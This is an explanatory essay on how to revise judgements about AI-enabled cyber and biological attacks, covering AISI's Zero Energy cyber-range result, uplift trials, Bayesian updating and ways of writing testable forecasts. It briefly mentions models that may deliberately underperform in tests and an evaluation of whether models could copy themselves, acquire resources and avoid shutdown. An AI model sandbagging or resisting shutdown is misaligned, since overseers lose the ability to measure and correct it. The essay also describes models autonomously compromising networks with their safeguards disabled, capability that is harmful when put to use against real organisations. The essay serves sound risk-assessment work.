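# Revising judgements about AI-enabled attacks as capabilities improve: how to state the conditions in advance

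## What judgements about AI-enabled attacks consist of

An AI-enabled attack is a cyber or biological attack in which an AI system supplies knowledge, labour or decisions that the attacker would otherwise lack or pay more for. Judgements about such attacks are stated beliefs about how likely or harmful they are, and governments, AI companies and academics all publish them. These judgements go out of date quickly because developers release stronger models every few months. In mid-2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". The security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes this warning in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security.

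At the start of 2024, someone might have judged that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, added little to attackers' abilities. For the harder parts of a cyberattack, this was close to the official view. In January 2024 the UK government's cyber-defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published a two-year forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The agency expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, mostly through more convincing phishing and quicker research on targets. For lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others on the same network, it forecast "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and none for novices. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it.

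On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network without human help. Much of that task is the kind of work for which the NCSC had expected little or no uplift. The period covered by the NCSC's forecast had ended by then, so the result does not refute it. But a person who still held the 2024 view would have to revise it, and it is not obvious how far, because that depends on exactly what the person had judged.

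### From a better model to more harm

A better model leads to more harm only if several conditions are met. The model has to be able to do the work in a test. Some attacker has to be able to get the same work out of it, and has to choose to. Defenders have to fail to stop the attack, and the attack has to do damage that would not have happened anyway. Evidence about one of these conditions can be of very little use in judging the next.

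Test results are the easiest evidence to come by. Most come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which evaluators score every model in the same way. Some evaluators instead express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As a caution about benchmarks, it describes an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition pitched at high-school level and then solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

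AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, is a harder test than either competition. It has three separate sections with strong access controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. The model starts on one machine with no login credentials for the network's Windows domains and must gain administrator control of the research section, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

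In some ways, the result considerably overstates what the models could do outside the laboratory. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, unlike the versions available to the public. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff watching, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than AISI intended. In other ways, the result understates what the models could do. AISI thinks that better tooling, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could all improve on it, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

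The success rate also no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, since both score 100%. This is called saturation, which happens when the best models nearly complete a test and their scores stop showing which is stronger. The two models still differ in time and cost. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

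AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which depends on the kind of attacker. A state hacking unit already has experts and may gain mainly speed, while a novice may gain an ability he never had. Schneier worries about the novice. Unskilled people have long been able to do damage with attack tools written by skilled people, and he expects AI to widen this gap between skill and ability. Safeguards on commercial models currently make this harder, but they will matter less once models of similar strength have downloadable weights, because users can strip the safeguards from those models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects this to happen during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that such models trail the leaders by four to six months.

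In biology, test scores are an even weaker guide to what an attacker could do. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But troubleshooting on paper is only one part of the work, and some experts argue that the need for equipment, regulated materials and hands-on procedure still stops novices. Uplift studies assess attackers' ability more directly by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but a later one, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially. Bengio and colleagues caution that the early studies were small, had potentially unrepresentative participants and became outdated quickly, and that researchers often have to use harmless substitute tasks for legal and safety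 reasons.

Published reports partly show whether attackers adopt the tools. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, leaving the critical decisions to humans. In September 2026 Anthropic described misuse that it had disrupted since the previous December, including a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that Anthropic itself conceded that such research could also serve vaccine development, so it is not clear that the requester was an attacker. With one exception, the reported cases did not involve the company's strongest models. Adoption may lag capability, the company may catch less of what happens on its newest models, or those models may have been available for less of the period.

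Defenders use AI too, but attackers may benefit sooner. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that AI can speed up reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities, while checking alerts and installing patches across a large organisation still requires coordination between teams and care not to break things. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that the advantage will move once both sides have comparable tools for finding weaknesses, and that the contest will then shift to whatever the tools cannot yet do.

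Damage is the hardest link to assess. Bengio and colleagues list large rises in data theft and ransomware between 2024 and 2025, including an 87% increase in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, but judge that AI's part in the trend appears limited and is probably secondary to other causes. Better detection can also make attacks look more frequent. By December 2026 the press was attributing specific harm to AI. Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after "an AI-powered hack". That description does not establish whether the attackers could have done the same without AI.

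The official assessments of 2026 follow this pattern, with firm findings about what models can do and uncertain ones about the consequences. In February, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks, but no reports of a real-world attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. They could not yet tell whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. On biology, they found models at or above expert level on many relevant benchmarks and mixed evidence of real-world uplift. In June the National Academies judged that AI would probably favour attackers in the near term and might favour defenders later, and that cyber capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. In July the United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* that safeguards could not keep pace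 with capabilities. The newest statement is the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which accompanied the Zero Energy result. According to Help Net Security, Haigh wrote in it that, given the level of security the NCSC usually finds, it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a portion of British company networks without human help. He added that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

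### Putting numbers on a judgement

Words such as "likely" hide disagreement, so it helps to state a credence, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person assigns to a claim. The NCSC similarly ties each of its standard phrases to a range of probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability that one thing is true if another is. Stating both credences and conditional probabilities lets people find out where they disagree.

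Suppose two analysts consider the claim that, within a year, a low-skilled criminal group will use AI to break into a British company and cause damage above a stated sum. The figures below are invented, and each is conditional on the rows above it being true.

| Link | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| A model can compromise a hardened network in a test | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Such a group could get similar work from a model it can obtain | 0.7 | 0.3 |
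| At least one such group tries | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Defenders fail to stop it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The damage exceeds the stated sum | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All of the above (product) | 0.13 | 0.006 |

The analysts agree completely about the model, but their estimates of the harm differ by a factor of more than 20. If both raise the top row to 1 because of the Zero Energy result, A's total rises to 0.14 and B's stays at about 0.006. Their disagreement barely changes unless the result also changes their estimates for a lower row. It might, because a cost of $168 per successful run bears on whether criminals will try. The product also covers only one route to harm, and attacks by states would need a separate table.

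This partly answers the question about the person from 2024. If the judgement was that models could not move through a network by themselves, Zero Energy almost overturns it. If the judgement was that AI would not noticeably increase the damage from cyberattacks, the same result justifies a smaller change, and most of the relevant evidence comes from other sources.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

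new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.2 that current models give untrained people substantial help in breaking into company networks. Her odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A team then announces that it will run a controlled uplift study. She thinks a clearly positive result has a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, since small studies sometimes mislead. If the result is clearly positive, the likelihood ratio is 6 and her new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a credence of 0.6. If it is not, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.9, or about 0.44, so her odds fall to about 0.11 and her credence to 0.1.

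A result can be surprising without having a large likelihood ratio. If it had a probability of 0.02 whether or not a claim is true, it is very surprising but should not change anyone's credence in that claim. AISI's failed prediction is a good reason to revise views of how fast models improve. What it implies about damage depends on how much more one expected such a result if AI-enabled attacks do serious harm than if they do not.

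A sign that everyone expects anyway has the same weakness. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. Naming a sign in advance was good practice, but ransomware can grow for reasons unrelated to AI. More of it is therefore only slightly more probable if attackers have harnessed AI than if they have not, which means the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. When the increases came, Bengio and colleagues could not attribute them mainly to AI.

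### What I will think and what I will do

A commitment about belief has the form "if X happens, my credence will go from this to that", while a commitment about action has the form "if X happens, I will do this". People often confuse the two, partly because AI companies' best-known advance commitments are about action. These commitments tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that the companies name in advance. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule out that the models would help novices, but they did not claim to have shown that the models would. The safeguards therefore don't prove that the companies believed in large uplift.

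A change in credence doesn't always call for a change in action, because action also depends on the stakes. If a precaution costs £1 million and would avert a loss of £100 million, it is worth taking at any credence above 0.01. A security manager whose credence rises from 0.02 to 0.2 therefore has no reason to do anything different. At another firm, where the same protection costs £10 million, the threshold is 0.1, so a manager who makes the same revision should now pay for it. It is also a mistake to resist a change in credence because it seems to require an expensive policy, since the policy may still cost too much at the new credence.

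Haigh's advice to British organisations in December 2026 contained both sorts of statement. His view of what the models could do had changed, and he told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He said his practical recommendations (patching within hours, reducing exposure to the internet and keeping tested backups) were more urgent but not new.

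## Writing a judgement that evidence can count against

*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, October 2026) reports experts' view that AI is driving a rise in attacks. That may well be true, but it is hard to think of an event that would disprove it. If the number of attacks fell next year, people who hold this view could argue that the remaining ones were worse. If the number rose, people who think the danger is hyped could attribute the rise to better detection.

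The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risk, apply a similar standard to risk assessments. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, they object to predictions that use words such as "significantly" because these are hard to falsify. If a forecaster instead predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten, and the yearly loss figures don't change, everyone can see that something is wrong with the forecast.

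Many scientists preregister their studies by publishing the hypothesis and the method of analysis before they collect the data, so that they can't change either to fit the results. Someone with a judgement about AI-enabled attacks can do the same, which stops them from rescuing a failed claim by deciding afterwards what it meant. But the claim has to be worded clearly enough for a stranger to check it years later.

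### The parts of a testable judgement

Here is an invented judgement that will serve as a running example:

> Between 1 July 2027 and 31 December 2028, at least one cyberattack will cause over $1 billion in damage, with most technical steps publicly attributed to AI agents.

(An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of steps with software tools, without a person directing each one.) The researcher who wrote the sentence has a credence of 4%. People who disagree with her can use the same sentence with a different number. Someone who says "the danger is hyped" might have a credence of 1%, and someone who says "AI makes attacks much more dangerous" might have a credence of 20%.

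To write such a sentence, she has to choose the actor, the kind of attack, the amount of harm, what counts as AI's contribution, the period, the probability, and who judges the outcome.

Her example allows any attacker. A narrower version could cover only amateurs or only states. RAND, an American research institute, ranks attackers from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). A claim about amateurs would be more useful to a developer deciding how strictly to guard a model, but it can be settled only if investigators identify the attacker, and their findings may be disputed. In October 2026, for example, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*), and North Korea denied it.

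The example covers cyberattacks because biological attacks are too rare to test a judgement within a few years. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years still puts an upper limit on the risk. Other testable claims about biology usually have to be about something that happens before an attack. For instance, one could predict that an uplift study will find by a certain date that novices with an AI model complete twice as many harmless laboratory tasks as novices without one.

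Choosing the amount of harm involves a harder trade-off. A $100 billion catastrophe is closer to what people fear most, but it probably won't happen before 2029 even if AI makes attacks far more dangerous, so the researcher would learn almost nothing by waiting. Losses of $1 million are common, so a claim about them would resolve quickly and she could compare many predictions with results. But she would struggle to separate AI's contribution from everything else that drives cybercrime.

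One billion dollars is a compromise, and at least one AI company uses the same figure. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Another developer, Magic, sets its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. Evaluators may be able to check for that sooner, but cheaper attacks don't necessarily do more damage.

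"Damage" needs a definition too. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the exchange froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. The loss was about $6.3 billion before recoveries and $3.5 billion after them, and customers may lose nothing, since Binance has promised to cover them. The choice of definition doesn't change the judgement for a theft this large, but it could for a theft of $1.5 billion. The researcher counts losses before recoveries because they better reflect what the attackers were able to do.

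AI's contribution is the hardest part to define. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, contains the claim that attacks that "include AI" already cost far more than $20 billion a year. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much of the harm AI added. A criminal who uses a chatbot to tidy up a phishing email has carried out an attack that includes AI, but he might have stolen just as much without the chatbot.

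Labels such as "AI-assisted" have the same problem. The OECD's *Boltz Suspends Bitcoin Swap Services After AI-Assisted Cyber Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives no indication of how much of the work AI did, and its summary is AI-generated.

The running example therefore requires that AI agents did most of the technical steps. Two attacks from autumn 2026 came too early to count, but they are useful for testing the wording. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the Binance thieves spent five months getting in. They used a tampered developer tool, fake job interviews, malware and stolen credentials, and at one stage used Binance's internal AI tool to help take over two engineers' computers. This attack easily passes the test for damage, but on the published account it fails the test for AI's contribution.

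The other attack has the opposite result. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that a hacker broke into more than 100 companies' websites for about $5,000. The agents worked almost autonomously, according to *Hackerul care a spart peste 100 de site-uri cu AI*, a Romanian account of the Reuters investigation that uncovered the campaign. But nobody has reported large losses, and the machinery maker Deere found no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information. The case also shows that the wording doesn't settle whether this was one attack or a hundred. The researcher decides to count a campaign by one attacker as one attack.

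She starts the period in the future so that she can't already know of an attack that qualifies. A longer period would give such an attack more time to happen, but she would wait longer for an answer. The attribution must come from a government agency, the victim or an established security firm. She allows until 30 June 2029 for this, because investigations take time. If nobody has described the technical steps by then, the answer is no. A colleague with a higher credence will settle borderline cases. Under these rules, an attack run by AI doesn't count if the victim keeps quiet about it, so her credence that an attack run by AI will happen, whether or not it is disclosed, should be somewhat above 4%.

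### A real question about state attacks

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a forecasting question about a claim of this type. It opened on 19 December 2025, and 67 people made 327 forecasts before it closed on 1 July 2026. To count as a "yes", an attack had to make substantial use of AI and disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power, hospitals or financial services, in one of 19 G20 countries. A G20 government, a major security firm or a similar body also had to link the attack to a state. All of this had to happen before the closing date. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the event did not happen.

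The question usefully names the bodies whose attribution counts and excludes pure espionage, blocked attacks and shutdowns that defenders order as a precaution. Its weakest part is the test for AI's contribution. AI-written phishing emails could count as substantial use, and a credible report calling the attack "AI-assisted" is enough to meet the test. The threshold for disruption is also low, since the examples include a two-hour outage and a loss of more than $1 million.

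If the question had still been open when the hackers robbed Binance, the FBI's statement would have met the attribution requirement. The internal AI tool might have met the AI-use requirement, because the criteria list AI-assisted movement through a network. The answer would then have depended on whether Binance counts as financial infrastructure within a G20 country. Forecasters would have learned little about AI from a "yes" on those grounds, because AI was one tool among several in the theft. They wouldn't learn much from a "no" either, because the question excluded criminals without ties to a state, so AI could have greatly increased ordinary cybercrime without affecting the result.

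The question's wording also required the attribution to come before 1 July, so an attack in June that a government blamed on a state in August would not have counted. The researcher in the running example therefore allows an extra six months for attribution.

The crowd's 4% was its last forecast before the question closed, so it doesn't represent the crowd's view of the whole period. A forecaster who gave 30% in December and thought an attack equally likely on any day should have come down to under 3% with two weeks left and no attack. A forecast therefore needs a date as well as a probability. The 4% in the running example is the researcher's credence before the period begins.

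### A prediction without a probability

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on long tasks by themselves. This prediction is about AI capabilities, not attacks, but anyone who believed it would have reason to expect more capable attackers.

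Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, is an attempt to make the prediction precise enough to fail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI of roughly this level.) Its author infers from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI could do three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help
- do virtually all the remote scientific work at a typical company in most relevant fields
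- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The prediction is clearly false, on this reading, if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

That is a big improvement, but a wide range of outcomes would still not settle the prediction. If AI could do AI research by itself but not most office jobs, the prediction would be neither clearly true nor clearly false, and no one is responsible for deciding what counts as obvious. The best systems might also exist only inside a company, whose employees could then judge the prediction well before the public could.

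Anthropic didn't attach a probability, and its statements differ in strength. In one it "expects" powerful AI by early 2027, and in another it says powerful AI "could" emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The author assumes Anthropic meant about 50%, and personally estimates 6% under the stricter definition. The failure of powerful AI to arrive in time is therefore about 1.9 times as probable (0.94/0.5) on the author's figure as on the one assumed for Anthropic. That outcome would be fairly weak evidence, and the author accepts that one failed forecast at 50% shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

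July 2027 was also a long way off, so the author worked backwards to what should happen sooner if Anthropic was right. By June 2026, for example, research engineers at AI companies should be working almost three times as fast, and AI should usually succeed at tasks that take an employee two weeks. If something like that happened, the author would raise the 6% to perhaps 15%. This is a condition for revision, a commitment made in advance to change a credence by a specified amount if a specific, observable result occurs.

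The author was wary of a popular measure, the share of code that AI writes. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, yet the engineers reported working only 20–40% faster. A prediction about lines of code could therefore come true without the large speedup that people care about.

### Splitting a judgement into factors

The running example gives one answer, and it may not come until 2029. Splitting a judgement into factors lets evidence count against part of it sooner. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the expected damage as a product:

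yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They made one estimate for attackers with little or no help from AI and others for attackers with full access to AI systems of a given ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses similar factors and adds one for how the developer releases the model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that without AI, 200 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That is 100 successes and $50 million in damage a year. A researcher thinks that AI will raise these figures to 300 groups, 15 attempts each and a 6% chance of success, with the same damage per success. That would mean 270 successes and $135 million in damage a year, 2.7 times as much. Most of the increase comes from the number of attempts, which rises by a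 factor of 2.25, while the chance of success rises by a factor of 1.2.

If police later find that there are still only 200 groups, her estimate falls to $90 million, or 1.8 times the original figure, but she doesn't have to change her view of how much AI helps each group. A test such as AISI's Zero Energy mainly provides evidence about the chance of success, and little about the number of groups.

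Murray and colleagues split the chance of success further, into the steps an attacker must complete, such as getting into a network and moving through it. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each factor, assuming an AI system could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other kinds of attack, the estimates came from a language model playing the roles of five experts.

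With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine cases. None of the four factors was the main cause in every case, so someone who watches only attackers' skill could miss much of the change. But in the one case that both humans and the language model estimated, their figures for the increase in damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. Even the estimates without AI are uncertain, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

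A judgement can also be split too finely. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper explains that narrow factors are easier to estimate and to match with benchmarks. But a list of steps will leave out some routes to success that an expert would have allowed for in an overall estimate. Experts may also picture different methods at different steps, so that the combined figure doesn't describe any attack that could really happen.

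The running example can be split into two probabilities. The researcher might put the probability of at least one attack costing over $1 billion during the period at 0.5. If any such attacks occur, the probability that at least one meets the test for AI's contribution might be 0.08. Multiplying the two gives 0.04. The Binance theft is relevant mostly to the first probability, and the campaign against 100 websites mostly to the second.

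### Where the comparison with science fails

A judgement written down early can still be a poor test. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) defines a severe test as one that probably won't confirm a hypothesis if the hypothesis is false. An example is a pregnancy test that counts as positive only if five separate tests are all positive. Someone could preregister the claim that AI will play some part in a cyberattack in 2027, but that claim would almost certainly come true whether or not AI makes attacks more dangerous.

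Even in science, scholars disagree about how much preregistration helps. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) argues that preregistration may help readers judge severity as the philosopher Deborah Mayo defines it, but not as Popper did. For judgements about attacks, the main benefit is that a dated record stops people from misremembering what they thought.

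Probability is a bigger problem for the comparison. Popper's standard works best for claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. A 4% credence that an attack will happen is compatible with either outcome. Popper saw this difficulty and suggested that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations. But a 4% event is not that improbable, and anyone who gives many events a 4% chance will see a few of them happen.

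The outcome can favour one credence over another. Suppose the researcher's colleague gives the running example 20%, compared with her 4%. If the attack happens, that outcome was five times as probable on his figure as on hers. If it doesn't, the outcome was only 0.96/0.80, or 1.2, times as probable on hers as on his. She would need about nine 18-month periods in a row without an attack, or more than 13 years, to gain as much support as he would get from one attack. This assumes that the periods are independent and that neither person's credence changes.

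More predictions would help. If she made 100 unrelated predictions at 4%, about four should come true, and if 15 did, she would have good reason to think her credences were too low. But no one can make 100 unrelated predictions about billion-dollar cyberattacks in the next few years, so she will have to rely mostly on results that arrive sooner and more often.

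## Choosing the evidence to watch

An indicator is a measurement or event that someone watches because its outcome bears on a judgement. The researcher with the 4% credence could watch dozens of indicators, from exam scores to ransomware payments, but she would learn very little from most. A good indicator has an outcome that is much more probable if her judgement is wrong, and AI-run attacks are about to become very damaging, than if it is right. The outcome also has to arrive before the harm, and it can't have happened already.

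The last requirement is easy to break, even though it sounds obvious. Someone who decided in autumn 2026 to start worrying once a model took over a simulated company network would have been waiting for something the best models had already done several times.

### Ranking indicators before the results come in

One way to compare indicators is to ask how far each would move her credence on average:

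average change = P(it happens) × change if it happens + P(it doesn't) × change if it doesn't

Both changes count as positive, whichever way she moves. Here are three candidates with invented figures, all to be settled by mid-2027.

| Candidate | Probability | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-run attack shuts down a national power grid | 0.2% | 50% | 3.9% | 0.18 points |
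| A large security firm finds that AI agents did most of the technical work in a tenth of the intrusions it investigated | 20% | 8% | 3% | 1.6 points |
| A new model beats experts in a multiple-choice security exam | 99% | 4.01% | 3% | 0.02 points |

Her two later credences, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 4%, because otherwise she would already have a reason to change her mind.

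The attack on the grid would shock her most, but it is so improbable that she will almost certainly learn nothing by waiting for it. The exam will almost certainly turn out as she expects. The security firm's finding is the best of the three to watch because she is unsure what it will be and either answer would change her judgement. She should still write down now what she would think after an attack on the grid, since this takes no real effort and she may not think clearly when one happens.

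### How 22 people searched for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view, or narrow a disagreement, more than the answers to other questions would. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an eight-week search for cruxes with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of accurate prediction.

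The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. By the end, the median concerned participant gave this a probability of 20%, down from 25%, and the median sceptic gave it 0.12%, up from 0.10%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

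The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe given a "yes". FRI worked out the probability given a "no" from these answers. It then scored the questions with a logarithmic version of average change, called the value of information:

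value of information = P(yes) × D(credence if yes, credence now) + P(no) × D(credence if no, credence now)

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it gives more weight to changes at low probabilities than subtraction does. FRI also expressed each score as a share of the maximum, which a person would get from a question whose answer revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. Suppose someone gives the catastrophe a probability of 20% and a "yes" a probability of 35%. If she would move to 28% on a "yes" and 15.7% on a "no", the question scores 2.1% of the maximum. The security firm's finding in the table scores 2.6% and the attack on the grid 1.1%. The order stays the same, but the gap is much smaller.

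Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the one each group would learn most from was about the views of people like themselves. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk (2.4% of the maximum for the median participant). For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to think that AI had at least a 5% chance of causing extinction (1.2%). It is reasonable to learn from people one trusts, but they have to be looking at other evidence, or everyone will wait for someone else to change their mind first.

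FRI separately scored how much each question would narrow the disagreement. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or roughly one percentage point out of 23. Most of this narrowing would come from the concerned participant becoming less concerned if the answer was "no". If it was "yes", the gap would widen to about 30 points.

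The cruxes may have explained so little for several reasons. 2100 is a long way off, and the participants may have missed better questions. The sceptics' low credences also limited how much change they could expect. Someone with a credence of 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later reach 1%. Likewise, the researcher with a credence of 4% can't consistently think there is more than a 20% chance of later reaching 20%. The rankings are also uncertain, because each group had only 11 people and most forecasts took about ten minutes. When FRI resampled the data, much of the order among the sceptics' questions looked like noise.

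One question asked whether at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 would rely on AI and whether a breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. It scored close to zero for both groups, but they were judging the risk of extinction by 2100. The same result would matter far more to someone judging the damage from cyberattacks, so a ranking of indicators made for one judgement can't be reused for another.

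### Exams, puzzles and simulated networks

Knowledge benchmarks, which test what a model knows with exam-style questions, are the least direct evidence of harm. They are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that it is reassuring when a model fails an easy test, but that a model can pass one and still be far from able to guide an amateur through making a weapon. Even a failure can mislead, because models may deliberately underperform in tests, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*.

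Hacking puzzles are slightly closer to real attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished puzzles. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They point out that tests concentrate on exploiting software weaknesses and often overlook other stages where AI could help, such as researching a target and avoiding detection. Puzzles also go out of date quickly. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, evaluators moved from multiple-choice questions to puzzles to whole simulated networks within about two years, and models soon score near the maximum on even the hardest tests.

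Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to break in, move from machine to machine and reach a goal, so they test whether it can connect the steps of an attack without help. In 2026 AISI first reported 3 completed runs out of 10 on its ranges, and later 6 out of 10. With so few runs, a rise this large would occur more than one time in ten even if the true success rate hadn't changed. The Zero Energy result of 12 completed runs out of 12 is much firmer, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would achieve it only about 3% of the time.

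Ranges mislead mainly because of what they leave out. Zero Energy, for example, had no security staff. Real attackers also use different tools and face messier networks. And a test on a range ends when the model reaches its goal, so it doesn't show whether a criminal could then collect a ransom or sell what he stole.

Cyber ranges saturate within months. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, two of AISI's ranges were nearly saturated and models had not yet solved a third, called Doing Life. By December, two models were completing the Zero Energy range every time. A researcher who uses a range as an indicator therefore has to pick one that is still hard for models, and check that it is still hard just before she writes it down.

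### Trials with people

Uplift trials are closer to harm than tests of a model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. Their main measure is a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

Suppose 5 of 50 novices complete a harmless task without the model and 20 of 50 complete it with the model. The uplift, which is the ratio of the two success rates, is 4. If the model alone also succeeds 40% of the time, the novices probably added nothing, and the trial mostly measured what the model can do by itself.

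If some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio of the two success rates is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has let people do something they couldn't do before. But a small trial can produce an infinite ratio by chance. If 5% of novices can do the task unaided, more than a third of random groups of 20 novices will include nobody who can.

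Trials also mislead because success at harmless substitute tasks may not predict success at the dangerous ones. This matters most in biology, where real attacks are too rare to check the prediction against. Small trials can also miss real uplift, so Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry them.

A trial's results are more likely to go out of date than to saturate, because large trials can take months and models change in weeks. Active Site's trial of novices in a laboratory, for example, used models from mid-2025. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. That would take less work than running a new trial, but it will work badly once the benchmarks saturate, because two models with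 the same perfect score would get the same estimate.

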